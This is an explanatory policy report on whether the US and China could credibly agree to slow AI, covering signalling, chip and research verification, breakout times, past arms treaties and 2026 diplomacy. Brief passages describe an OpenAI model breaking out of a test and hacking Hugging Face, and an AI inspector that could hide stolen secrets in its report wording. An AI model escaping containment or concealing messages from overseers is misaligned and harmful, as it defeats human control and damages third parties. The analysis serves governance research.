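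*Tying hands* means accepting a penalty that applies only if the government breaks its word. For example, Congress could pass a law requiring the president to consult it before a first strike, so that an attack in defiance of Congress would be politically damaging. Such a law would need careful wording, since a 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-run attack might meet neither condition. Patell and Guest think stronger congressional powers would help, but they consider damage to a government's reputation "probably insufficient" on its own. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country may not care what other governments think.

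*Sunk costs* are payments the government makes up front, whatever it does later. For example, it could spend heavily now on research into making AI systems obey written rules that include respect for other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest consider sunk costs poorly suited to showing restraint. Suppose an aggressive government gains 100 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If it spends 30 on the research, those payoffs become 70 and −30, so attacking is just as attractive as before. It would also be willing to pay 30 to avoid a preventive war while it waited for a chance to attack. The United States would want much of this research anyway, so paying for it reveals little about its intentions.

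*Installment costs* also have to be paid whatever the government does, but they fall due later. An example would be a commitment to fund the same research every year. Patell and Guest judge these just as negatively, because an aggressive government would keep paying until it was ready to attack.

*Reducible costs* are payments the government makes now but can recover by behaving well. Like Plan A, Patell and Guest suggest putting American AI chips abroad and using them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. They consider this one of the more promising signals because it doesn't depend on voters or on America's reputation. If the chips were worth 30, an aggressive government would still attack, but if they were worth 120, it would be better off keeping its promise.

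The rival doesn't need to find out what kind of government it is dealing with, as long as the penalty is large enough to restrain even an aggressive one. A penalty that large would be hard to arrange, since the gain from dominance could be enormous and Congress would be reluctant to send so many chips abroad. A superintelligent military might also be able to take the chips back, though it would have to strike the host country and the rival at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

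Any of these measures could backfire by suggesting that the United States is close to a breakthrough. Special rules for AI-designed weapons might reassure China about how the United States would use them, but they might also convince China that such weapons are coming soon.

### Removing the option to attack

A *foreclosure guarantee* would make an attack impossible or extremely difficult, whatever the government wanted. Patell and Guest's example is an *active shield*, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. A simpler version would be a missile that disables itself on entering a particular country's airspace. The missile would only have to detect its own location, while a full active shield would have to identify who had started the war, and both sides would have an incentive to feed it false information.

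Active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal and the rival was sure that nobody could remove the restrictions or secretly build unrestricted weapons. Patell and Guest think a rival that was sure of this would be completely reassured about those weapons. But they regard the idea as speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

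The United States could instead build AI that refused to help attack other countries, which Forethought suggests as a way to protect middle powers. Retraining could remove this limit. Even without retraining, a model that refused every military request might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons. It could also help build a successor without the restriction.

The restriction could also cover successors, so that each system would help build only systems that would also refuse. The guarantee would then last much longer, but people would find it harder to correct mistakes, as they would with an AI that enforces a treaty. A government could therefore reassure its rivals about its intentions while increasing the risk that everyone loses control of AI.

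### How much reassurance is enough?

These difficulties are greatest if a rival is certain that the United States will become dominant and will want to use its power. In reality, a rival would doubt both, because dominance might be technically impossible (as Fearon thinks), the United States might not achieve it, and an American government might leave the rival alone. Patell and Guest argue that these doubts make reassurance much easier.

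Measures too weak to reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage may be enough if the rival has doubts. A rival that is certain, and can tolerate a 20% risk of conquest, needs to believe that the chance of an attack afterwards is at most 20%. But if it thinks there is an 80% chance that dominance is possible and an 80% chance that the United States would achieve it, it can tolerate a 31% chance of an attack, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.31 is about 0.2. If both chances are 50%, it can tolerate an 80% chance of an attack.

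A rival that doubts AI will bring dominance could quickly change its mind after a series of breakthroughs, or if an American president keeps announcing that the winner will take everything. The United States would then have to offer much stronger guarantees at a time when it had more to gain by breaking them. This favors making commitments early, while both governments are still unsure who would benefit from breaking them.

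A promise also doesn't have to last forever, because the rival may expect to catch up in AI or gain some other military advantage, after which it could protect itself. If an American government has a 5% chance each year of turning aggressive, the chance of this happening at least once is about 14% over three years and 79% over thirty. A rival that could tolerate a 20% risk might accept a three-year promise but reject a permanent one.

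Patell and Guest suggest that a third party could hold American assets for a fixed period after AI reached a certain level. A rival state could use that time to improve its own AI or negotiate a new international order. But this helps only if the rival expects to be in a stronger position when the period ends. If the American lead is growing, the rival will be weaker in three years than it is today, and it may prefer to act before the promise expires.

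## Could an agreement be checked as AI becomes cheaper to build?

A government that can check what a rival is doing has less need to trust the rival's promises. To check an agreement to slow or halt AI, it would have to find out where the AI chips are, what their owners use them for, whether hidden facilities exist, and whether anyone is still doing forbidden research. Research is the hardest of these to check, and it matters more each year because it keeps making AI cheaper to build.

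Most proposals start with chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that developers need huge amounts of computing power to build the most advanced AI, and that data centers are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

| What a verifier must establish | Main methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Registries, inspections, chips that report their location | Registries and inspections could start now, but reporting chips need better protection against tampering |
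| What the chips are doing | Slower connections between chips, fingerprints of network traffic, monitoring hardware | Prototypes exist for some parts, and a full system would probably take a few years |
| Whether hidden facilities exist | Satellite images, power and supply-chain data, spying, whistleblowers | Available now, but weak against small sites |
| Whether forbidden research continues | Interviews, whistleblowers, lists of approved training methods | Needs laws and staff more than new technology, and is weakest against secret state teams |

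Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of development. But they found that physical access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who can count the chips in a building doesn't need chips that report their own location. How soon an agreement could start therefore depends a lot on how much access governments will accept.

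### Finding the chips

A registry would track each chip from the factory to its owner. Under Plan A, factories, buyers and data centers would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell, according to Astral Codex Ten. Inspectors could then install cameras to make sure no one removed chips. Scher and colleagues propose converting data centers with more than 10,000 H100s into monitored sites where possible, and moving the chips from small clusters into fewer buildings. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government track sales of American chips now and use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

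Chips could also prove roughly where they are by replying to servers in known places. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so the chips need strong protection against tampering.

### Checking what the chips do

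Chips training a model together constantly exchange large updates, while chips running a finished model mostly send out text, which is very little data. Inspectors could therefore slow the connections between groups of chips enough to obstruct training without much affecting ordinary use. A full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than a day over a connection of 10 megabytes a second. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from use, and another group has built a prototype. Inspectors wouldn't need to read any code, but developers could get around some of the limits with training methods that communicate less.

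Inspectors could learn more from records of network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world. The tap computes a *hash* of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data contains. The owner keeps the data, and the verifier gets only the fingerprints. The verifier then picks some records at random, and the owner loads the originals into a secure computer, which compares them with the fingerprints and reruns the declared program to see whether it produces the same output. According to MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, this could show whether a data center was training models or running only approved ones.

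The verifier can catch large violations by checking relatively few records. If 1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 500 at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or less than 1%.

Finding a computer that both sides trust to do the checking is harder. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, concluded that with a serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years. But one scheme it described relied on a data center that both sides had verified, and Scher and Thiergart called shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order". *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* suggests avoiding the problem by having different computers repeat the same calculation, so that mismatched results would expose tampering. If that works against a hostile government, it removes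 one of the largest technical obstacles.

Governments also have to worry about what else inspectors learn. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools can make rules credible without exposing state or company secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more doubtful. Even a simple record of when chips were busy could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilize its computers. A rival could also store the records and analyze them years later with better AI. If a country responds by sharing less data, its rival becomes less certain that it is complying and asks for more access. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Daley suggests that the two countries test in advance how much each method reveals, but doesn't expect this to eliminate the problem.

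### Looking for hidden facilities

A country can look for secret data centers without its rival's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists satellite images, heat and energy use among the possible clues. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows that satellites already provide an independent check on what companies disclose about their largest sites. A site with 10,000 H100s is much harder to spot, because it might draw about 14 megawatts including cooling, which a large factory could also use.

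Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than rely on finding buildings, because improvements in distributed training let many small sites work together as one large site. But a chip registry can't reveal chips that were never entered in it, so the two methods have to support each other. If sales records show that 20,000 chips are missing, spies know to look for them.

The best source of information about a hidden project may be the engineers, electricians and researchers it needs, any of whom could report it. If 200 people know about the project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87% (1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>). If fear of prison lowers each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%. An agreement would therefore have to offer whistleblowers protection and support, such as a secure way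 to contact foreign inspectors, money, and a new home abroad for their families. Even then, a dictatorship could choose workers whose relatives it could punish.

### How long a cheat needs

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to build a forbidden system. Within that time, inspectors have to notice the violation and convince their governments of it, and the governments have to act. Daley writes that if inspectors find out only after someone has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

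Suppose a country hides 10,000 chips, each performing 4×10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training. Together they perform 4×10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take about eight years. Many of the chips might wear out first, and spies would have a long time to find them.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run that begins two years later needs a ninth of the computation and takes about eleven months. The country that waits finishes in just under three years, about five years sooner than if it had started immediately. It can also leave its chips switched off while it waits, so they use no power and give off no heat.

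The result depends heavily on how quickly algorithms improve:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Length of a run begun after two years | Earliest finish, including the best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 years | 7.9 years |
| 2 times | 2 years | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 11 months | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 29 days | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 19 hours | 1.1 years |

If inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a training run in progress, they would catch an eleven-month run 69% of the time, but a 29-day run only about 10% of the time.

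### How quickly does AI get cheaper to train?

Several estimates put the yearly gain in AI efficiency at about threefold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates, including one of 3.22 for running models, with a 90% range of 1.54 to 6.75. Another is that the computation needed for pretraining halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also gives a figure of about 3, but the 3.22 estimate seems to come from the same price data, so the two aren't independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6.

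The real figure could be much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, after allowing for the training that follows pretraining, which other estimates don't fully capture. The estimate of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. That is the right measure for a treaty meant to stop countries from copying today's best models. It is less useful for predicting when someone could build superintelligence, since there is no existing one to copy.

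A hidden project might not get the full benefit. Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement comes from better data, including text that stronger models generate, and a halt would mean no new, stronger models to learn from. Some improvements also work better at large scale. In one experiment, switching from an older design to the transformer, which modern language models use, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 6.3 in a tiny training run and 26 in a run thirty times as large. If most progress is like this, a small cluster gains less than the table suggests. Epoch AI considers the experiment good evidence that scale matters, but is wary of relying too much on one paper whose training runs were all very small.

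A recent result shows how quickly a fixed limit on training computation can become outdated. In September 2026 the AI company Magic announced in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. The run used roughly 1.6×10<sup>23</sup> operations, about half as many as GPT-3 in 2020, and cost about half a million dollars. MIRI's draft would ban training outright at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, well above what this run used. A base model needs further training before it can do most useful work, but pretraining is normally the most expensive stage.

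### Lowering the limit or restricting research

Governments could lower the limit on unmonitored computing clusters as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues calculate that if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks by two-thirds each year. Their draft agreement starts with a limit of 16 H100 chips, which would fall to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure this is possible, and they think it would be wrong even if it were.

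Averages can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Governments that reviewed the limit once a year might learn of such a discovery too late. A computing limit would therefore work only temporarily unless governments kept lowering it or also restricted research.

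A research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because someone can develop a new algorithm on a few ordinary computers, without a large building that satellites could photograph. Besides interviewing researchers, Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and would have inspectors examine the medium-sized training runs that their draft permits. An unfamiliar method in one of these runs would be evidence that someone had been doing forbidden research. Under this rule, Magic would have needed approval for its new methods, even though its training run was too small to be banned.

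These checks would probably stop most open research, because scientists need colleagues, funding and somewhere to publish. They would do less against a government that recruited fifty researchers and had them work in secret. But such a group would presumably progress more slowly than the whole field does now, so an imperfect ban could still lengthen breakout time considerably.

### Should researchers publish their methods?

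*AI 2040* takes the opposite approach, and its critics say it does too little to stop published research from making hidden projects more capable. Planned Obsolescence says the two countries would rely mainly on openness to decide what to regulate, since they can't ban a technique they don't know about.

The plan's defenders reply that it does try to slow algorithmic progress, by getting most gains in capability from larger training runs, which a hidden project can't copy. When companies did improve their algorithms, regulators would favor improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of practice tasks or software that works only with particular hardware. Companies would also have less reason to look for breakthroughs they couldn't keep to themselves.

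The last point is the weakest. Google published the transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their businesses on it, so researchers evidently make breakthroughs without expecting to own them. One of the scenario's authors has accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation rather than openness.

Another critic doubts that regulators could manage it. He imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper on making its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter, but the American regulator has only 200 staff and is busy with other complaints. By the time presidents discuss the method, companies in several countries have copied it. The critic guesses that this kind of oversight would at most halve the speed of progress. Halving the speed would turn a threefold yearly improvement into about a 1.7-fold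 one (the square root of 3), which would help a lot in the breakout example.

### Why the checks get harder

Reinforcement learning, like smaller training runs, would make an agreement harder to check. Much of the work is running the model on practice tasks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* explains that this requires little communication between chips, so slower connections don't obstruct it the way they obstruct pretraining. It also looks a lot like ordinary use, so inspectors would need to know why a company was running its models as well as how much traffic it sent.

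Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it use more computation on each problem. A limit that counts only training operations doesn't cover this. Daley therefore treats training computation as a warning sign that is useful for the near future but that the two countries would have to replace as the technology changed.

AI that does research makes both problems worse. METR (2026) cites self-reports that AI makes researchers roughly two to four times as productive, though the original reports include strong warnings about these figures. If AI doubled the speed of progress, a threefold yearly improvement would become ninefold. A secret project would also need fewer people, so fewer could expose it, and no one can get an AI system to alert a foreign embassy by appealing to its fear or conscience. But AI systems that do research need chips, so if inspectors could tell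 which computing jobs were research, checks on data centers would also be checks on research.

### AI inspectors

AI could help check an agreement. Scher and Thiergart describe an AI system that both countries trust to evaluate models without revealing anything sensitive. It could read a company's code and training records inside a sealed computer, report only whether the company had followed the rules, and then be erased, whereas a human inspector would remember what he had seen. It could also read far more records than people could, which would help distinguish reinforcement learning from ordinary use.

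Getting both countries to trust an AI inspector would be difficult. An inspector built in America might ignore American violations, or hide stolen secrets in the wording of its reports. Each country could supply its own inspector, with people investigating whenever the two disagreed, but both inspectors would have to be unable to send out more than a simple answer. Scher and Thiergart say this approach depends on favorable developments in AI. It is also circular, because the treaty's members don't yet know how to make advanced AI trustworthy, unless inspectors weaker than the systems they examine are good enough.

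Governments could also require the AI that does the research to refuse work that violates the agreement. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably build this into current systems after a few years of effort, but doing so might be extremely hard for much more capable systems.

### How much cheating is too much?

No system will find every chip, so governments have to decide how much risk to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that seismologists didn't choose either number. The two sides also disagreed on other issues, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

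For AI, the answer depends on what the agreement permits everyone else to do. *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for later detection. With the assumptions of the breakout example, a hidden stock of that size is far from harmless:

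| Hidden H100s | Time for 10<sup>27</sup> operations | Time for an equivalent run two years later, with threefold yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 11 months |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | 32 days |
| 500,000 | 58 days | 6 days |
| 1.5 million | 19 days | 2 days |

Under a halt, even the second row might be intolerable, because no permitted project is larger. Scher and colleagues therefore care about the number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. An *AI 2040* author similarly argues that 100,000 hidden chips might give a country little advantage under Plan A but a large one after a decade in which nobody else had advanced. A critic replies that a country without many robots or data centers would have to build them before its secret AI could conquer anyone, and that others would notice.

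The Plan A scenario allows the United States 5 billion chips in 2032, 10,000 times as many as a hidden project with 500,000. As long as the permitted projects keep growing and publish their methods, the hidden one falls further behind. But the permitted projects stop at the ceiling in the mid-2030s, and the hidden one doesn't have to. As a rough guide, it would need a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency to make up for having fewer chips. That would take more than eight years if efficiency improved threefold each year, but only four if it improved tenfold, which is within the scenario's pause of about five years.

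## Is coordination likely enough to rely on?

Even on the *AI 2040* team's highest estimate, its US-China deal has only about an 8% chance of happening (15%) and then working for a decade (52%). That is too unlikely to rely on, but raising the combined chance to 15% or 20% might be one of the most useful things a diplomat could do.

### Betting on a treaty and depending on one

Greenblatt estimates a 75% risk of AI takeover under Plan E, where almost nobody is willing to act, and a 7% risk under Plan A, where many governments cooperate closely. If campaigners and diplomats moved ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A, the overall risk would fall by 6.8 points, from about 38% to 31%. But Plan A would still have only a 15% chance of happening, so a strategy that needs a treaty would fail in the other 85% of cases.

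A government with limited attention may have to choose between pursuing a treaty and helping the leading company use its lead well. Suppose that putting everything into a treaty would give it a 15% chance, with Plan D (a small safety team and little else) as the result if the talks failed. Suppose that mostly helping the company would give the treaty only a 5% chance, but the fallback would be Plan C. On Greenblatt's figures, the risk of takeover is about 39% with the first strategy and 19% with the second. The first strategy would have the lower risk only if it gave the treaty more than about a two-thirds chance.

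People who think a company's lead is worth little get a very different answer. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk under Plan C at about 70%, and Lifland puts it at 28% under Plan A and 75% under Plan D. With those numbers, the treaty-only strategy breaks even if the chance of a treaty is about 15%. Whether betting on a treaty makes sense therefore depends on how bad the fallback is as well as how likely the treaty is.

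Depending on a treaty goes further than betting on one. A government depends on a treaty when it gives up precautions that it would need if the treaty never arrived or fell apart. It might leave its data centers poorly guarded, for instance, or a company might stop studying how to control dangerous models because it expects a ban on building them. Before anyone does this, six things should be true:

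- *Shared belief in the danger.* A government that sees superintelligence mainly as a prize will prefer to race, even if it trusts its rival to stop.
- *Few capable builders.* Two governments can watch each other fairly closely. If fifty could build the forbidden system, any one of them could ruin the agreement.
- *Cheating that shows before it pays.* Other countries have to discover a violation, agree on what it means and stop it before the cheat has a working system.
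- *Terms that leave no party much weaker.* A country that expects to end up at its rival's mercy will refuse to sign, or will sign and cheat.
- *Leaders who can bind their own companies.* A president's promise is worth little if private laboratories can legally ignore it.
- *Enough time.* Diplomats have to settle the terms, and engineers have to build the means of checking them, before someone builds what the agreement forbids.

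### Five older agreements

Countries have sometimes cooperated with several of these conditions missing, so the historical record gives some idea of which ones matter most.

In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take charge of all dangerous atomic work. Many people believed in the danger, and only the United States had the bomb. But the Baruch Plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the control system was working, while the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and forgo a bomb of its own. The Soviets wanted the American bombs destroyed first. They rejected the plan and tested their own weapon in 1949. A halt to AI development would have a similar problem if it left China in second place for decades.

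The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, also left most of its members in second place, and nearly all of them have accepted that. Many had allies to protect them, and most didn't badly want a bomb. North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn. It announced its exit in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, so other governments knew roughly what was coming for more than three years and still didn't prevent it. Early detection helps only if someone is willing to act on it, and an AI project might leave much less than three years to do so.

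The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the two superpowers limited their missile defenses, lasted for 30 years. It ended after George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw. He thought the treaty no longer suited American interests, though he didn't accuse Russia of breaking it. Even leaders who can make their companies comply with an AI agreement may be unable to commit their successors to it. The agreement would probably have to survive several elections on both sides of the Pacific, and much faster changes in technology than the ABM Treaty did.

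The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, had no inspections. The Soviet Union helped found the treaty and then greatly expanded its own secret program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but learned the program's scale only when a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. This is discouraging for anyone relying on whistleblowers. If every insider had a 1% chance of reporting the program each year, it would have come out almost immediately. Most of the staff presumably knew only about their own part of the work, and all of them knew that traitors were severely punished.

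The most successful of the five is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined it. Stopping cost the companies that made the old gases fairly little, because they could also make and sell the replacements. The largest producer, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop making the most harmful gases. AI companies could sell specialized systems instead of general ones, but a government that wants military dominance has no obvious replacement for superintelligence. Plan A comes closest to offering one, since both countries are supposed to get enormous economic growth while they wait.

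### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to hold talks between their governments about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). But that month, Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) described a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

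Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first talks took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations. By then, fear of a catastrophe had pushed AI to the top of the agenda for the leaders' next summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But on the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi doesn't seem to have agreed entirely, since The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted them.

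The summit produced two official texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both governments announced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI (which the White House now calls "super intelligence") and a channel for communicating about incidents. The texts commit the two countries to talk again and to set up the channel, but they don't limit what either country may build. A later account, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), also describes the dialogue as having no commitment to slow AI development.

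The incident channel may be the more useful of the two. If an American model escaped and began attacking Chinese computers, a quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But the White House didn't define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). It also isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

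The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not promise to notify each other immediately about accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon until 1971. The AI channel between Washington and Beijing is still at the 1963 stage, with no agreement on when to use it. This year an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Because both companies are based in the United States, Washington could reasonably decide under the September texts that the incident did not concern Beijing, even though it was the kind of accident Chinese officials would most want to learn from.

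### Did the November exchange take place?

The September texts contained one promise with a date, which was to hold the next exchange. The White House said it would occur "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026". It is unclear whether the two governments kept this promise.

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the countries to swap methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met on November 19, but neither the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), nor Bessent's later description of the trip mentions a session of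 the dialogue. The two governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange, though they would have held that meeting anyway.

Bessent did say in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not make major military decisions alone, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This seems to go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But its scope is much less clear, because Bessent first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target might violate the first version but not the second.

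According to Xinhua, Xi said that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, but Xinhua reported no agreement about military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. An officer who approved every recommendation without reading it would presumably comply, and a foreign inspector couldn't easily tell the difference. The statement also has no bearing on training, so either country could build a superintelligence without breaking it. (Oddly, the countries in *AI 2040* would break it in the end, when they gave trusted AI the final say over nuclear weapons.)

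Trump's position has moved a little, from wanting to leave things alone in September to favoring at least some minimum safeguards in Shenzhen. But he also said that the leaders hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant and that he wouldn't allow strong regulation, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his administration tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said in an interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also reports that the leaders were friendly but the disputes over chips remained unresolved.

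That currently makes fair terms hard to imagine. An agreement would require the United States to feel safe without a growing lead and China to feel safe without catching up. The two governments have not yet publicly discussed either condition.

### The United Nations and Congress

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His call isn't binding. The General Assembly could endorse such a framework, but its resolutions on matters like this are recommendations. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them.

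The two countries also disagree about the UN's role in governing AI. A Chinese spokesman said in September that the UN should be central, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Kratsios wrote the same week that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The United States does work with smaller groups. Asked in November about an AI declaration it had signed with nine other countries, a Chinese spokeswoman criticized closed and exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

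Congress may matter more than the UN for now, because a president who promised China to restrain American companies would need the power to do it. The administration has already ordered a halt to the deployment of one Anthropic model, so it has some power to improvise. But companies can challenge such orders in court, and Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that the orders would last ten years.

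As of early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of them is law, so none yet binds any company. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block individual models but wouldn't set general safety standards that every developer had to meet.
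- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. This might not help with the most dangerous systems, which a company could use internally without releasing them.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

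The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a slowdown agreement would need, because it would let the government see what companies were training and tell them to slow down. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that AI can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time.

China's government can probably direct its companies more easily because courts and elections constrain it little, but it may not be able to find all the smuggled chips.

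### What developers have promised

Companies could in principle coordinate without waiting for governments. On November 9, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, joined six countries in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have their systems tested by outsiders "where appropriate", The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limit on risk, so each company can decide when testing is appropriate.

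Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign. Google's absence matters most for a slowdown, because Google is one of the three companies with the strongest public models. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training while Google continued, Google would probably be the clear leader within a few months. The governments that signed, such as France and Canada, can't stop Google from training models in American data centers.

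OpenAI has shown that a leading company can pause some of its AI development, at least briefly. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

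These pauses are encouraging, since OpenAI stopped without any law requiring it to and made changes before it continued. But 11 days is only about a tenth of the current doubling time, so OpenAI gave up little by stopping. It also paused over internal problems that it could fix by itself. A pause until researchers solved alignment could last years, giving investors and staff a long time to notice that competitors were still working.

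Many of the companies' longer-term promises depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready in time. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a more flexible policy, arguing in part that stopping alone could leave less careful developers in the lead.

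This reasoning makes sense for each company, but it makes the group fragile. Suppose five companies each promise to keep a safeguard unless one of the others drops it, and each has an independent 90% chance of never dropping it unprompted. All five will keep it only 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>), and in the remaining cases one company's decision to drop it releases the others. If the promises were unconditional, the other four companies would still keep the safeguard after that lapse.

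A condition can also support restraint. A company could promise to stop if its main competitors stopped too, which would leave it no worse off than they are. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a related promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful project that comes close to AGI first. But OpenAI would decide whether the project was careful enough and close enough, so the project couldn't count on the help. A promise to stop together would work better if an outside inspector decided when its conditions were met.

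### Is it legal for companies to pause together?

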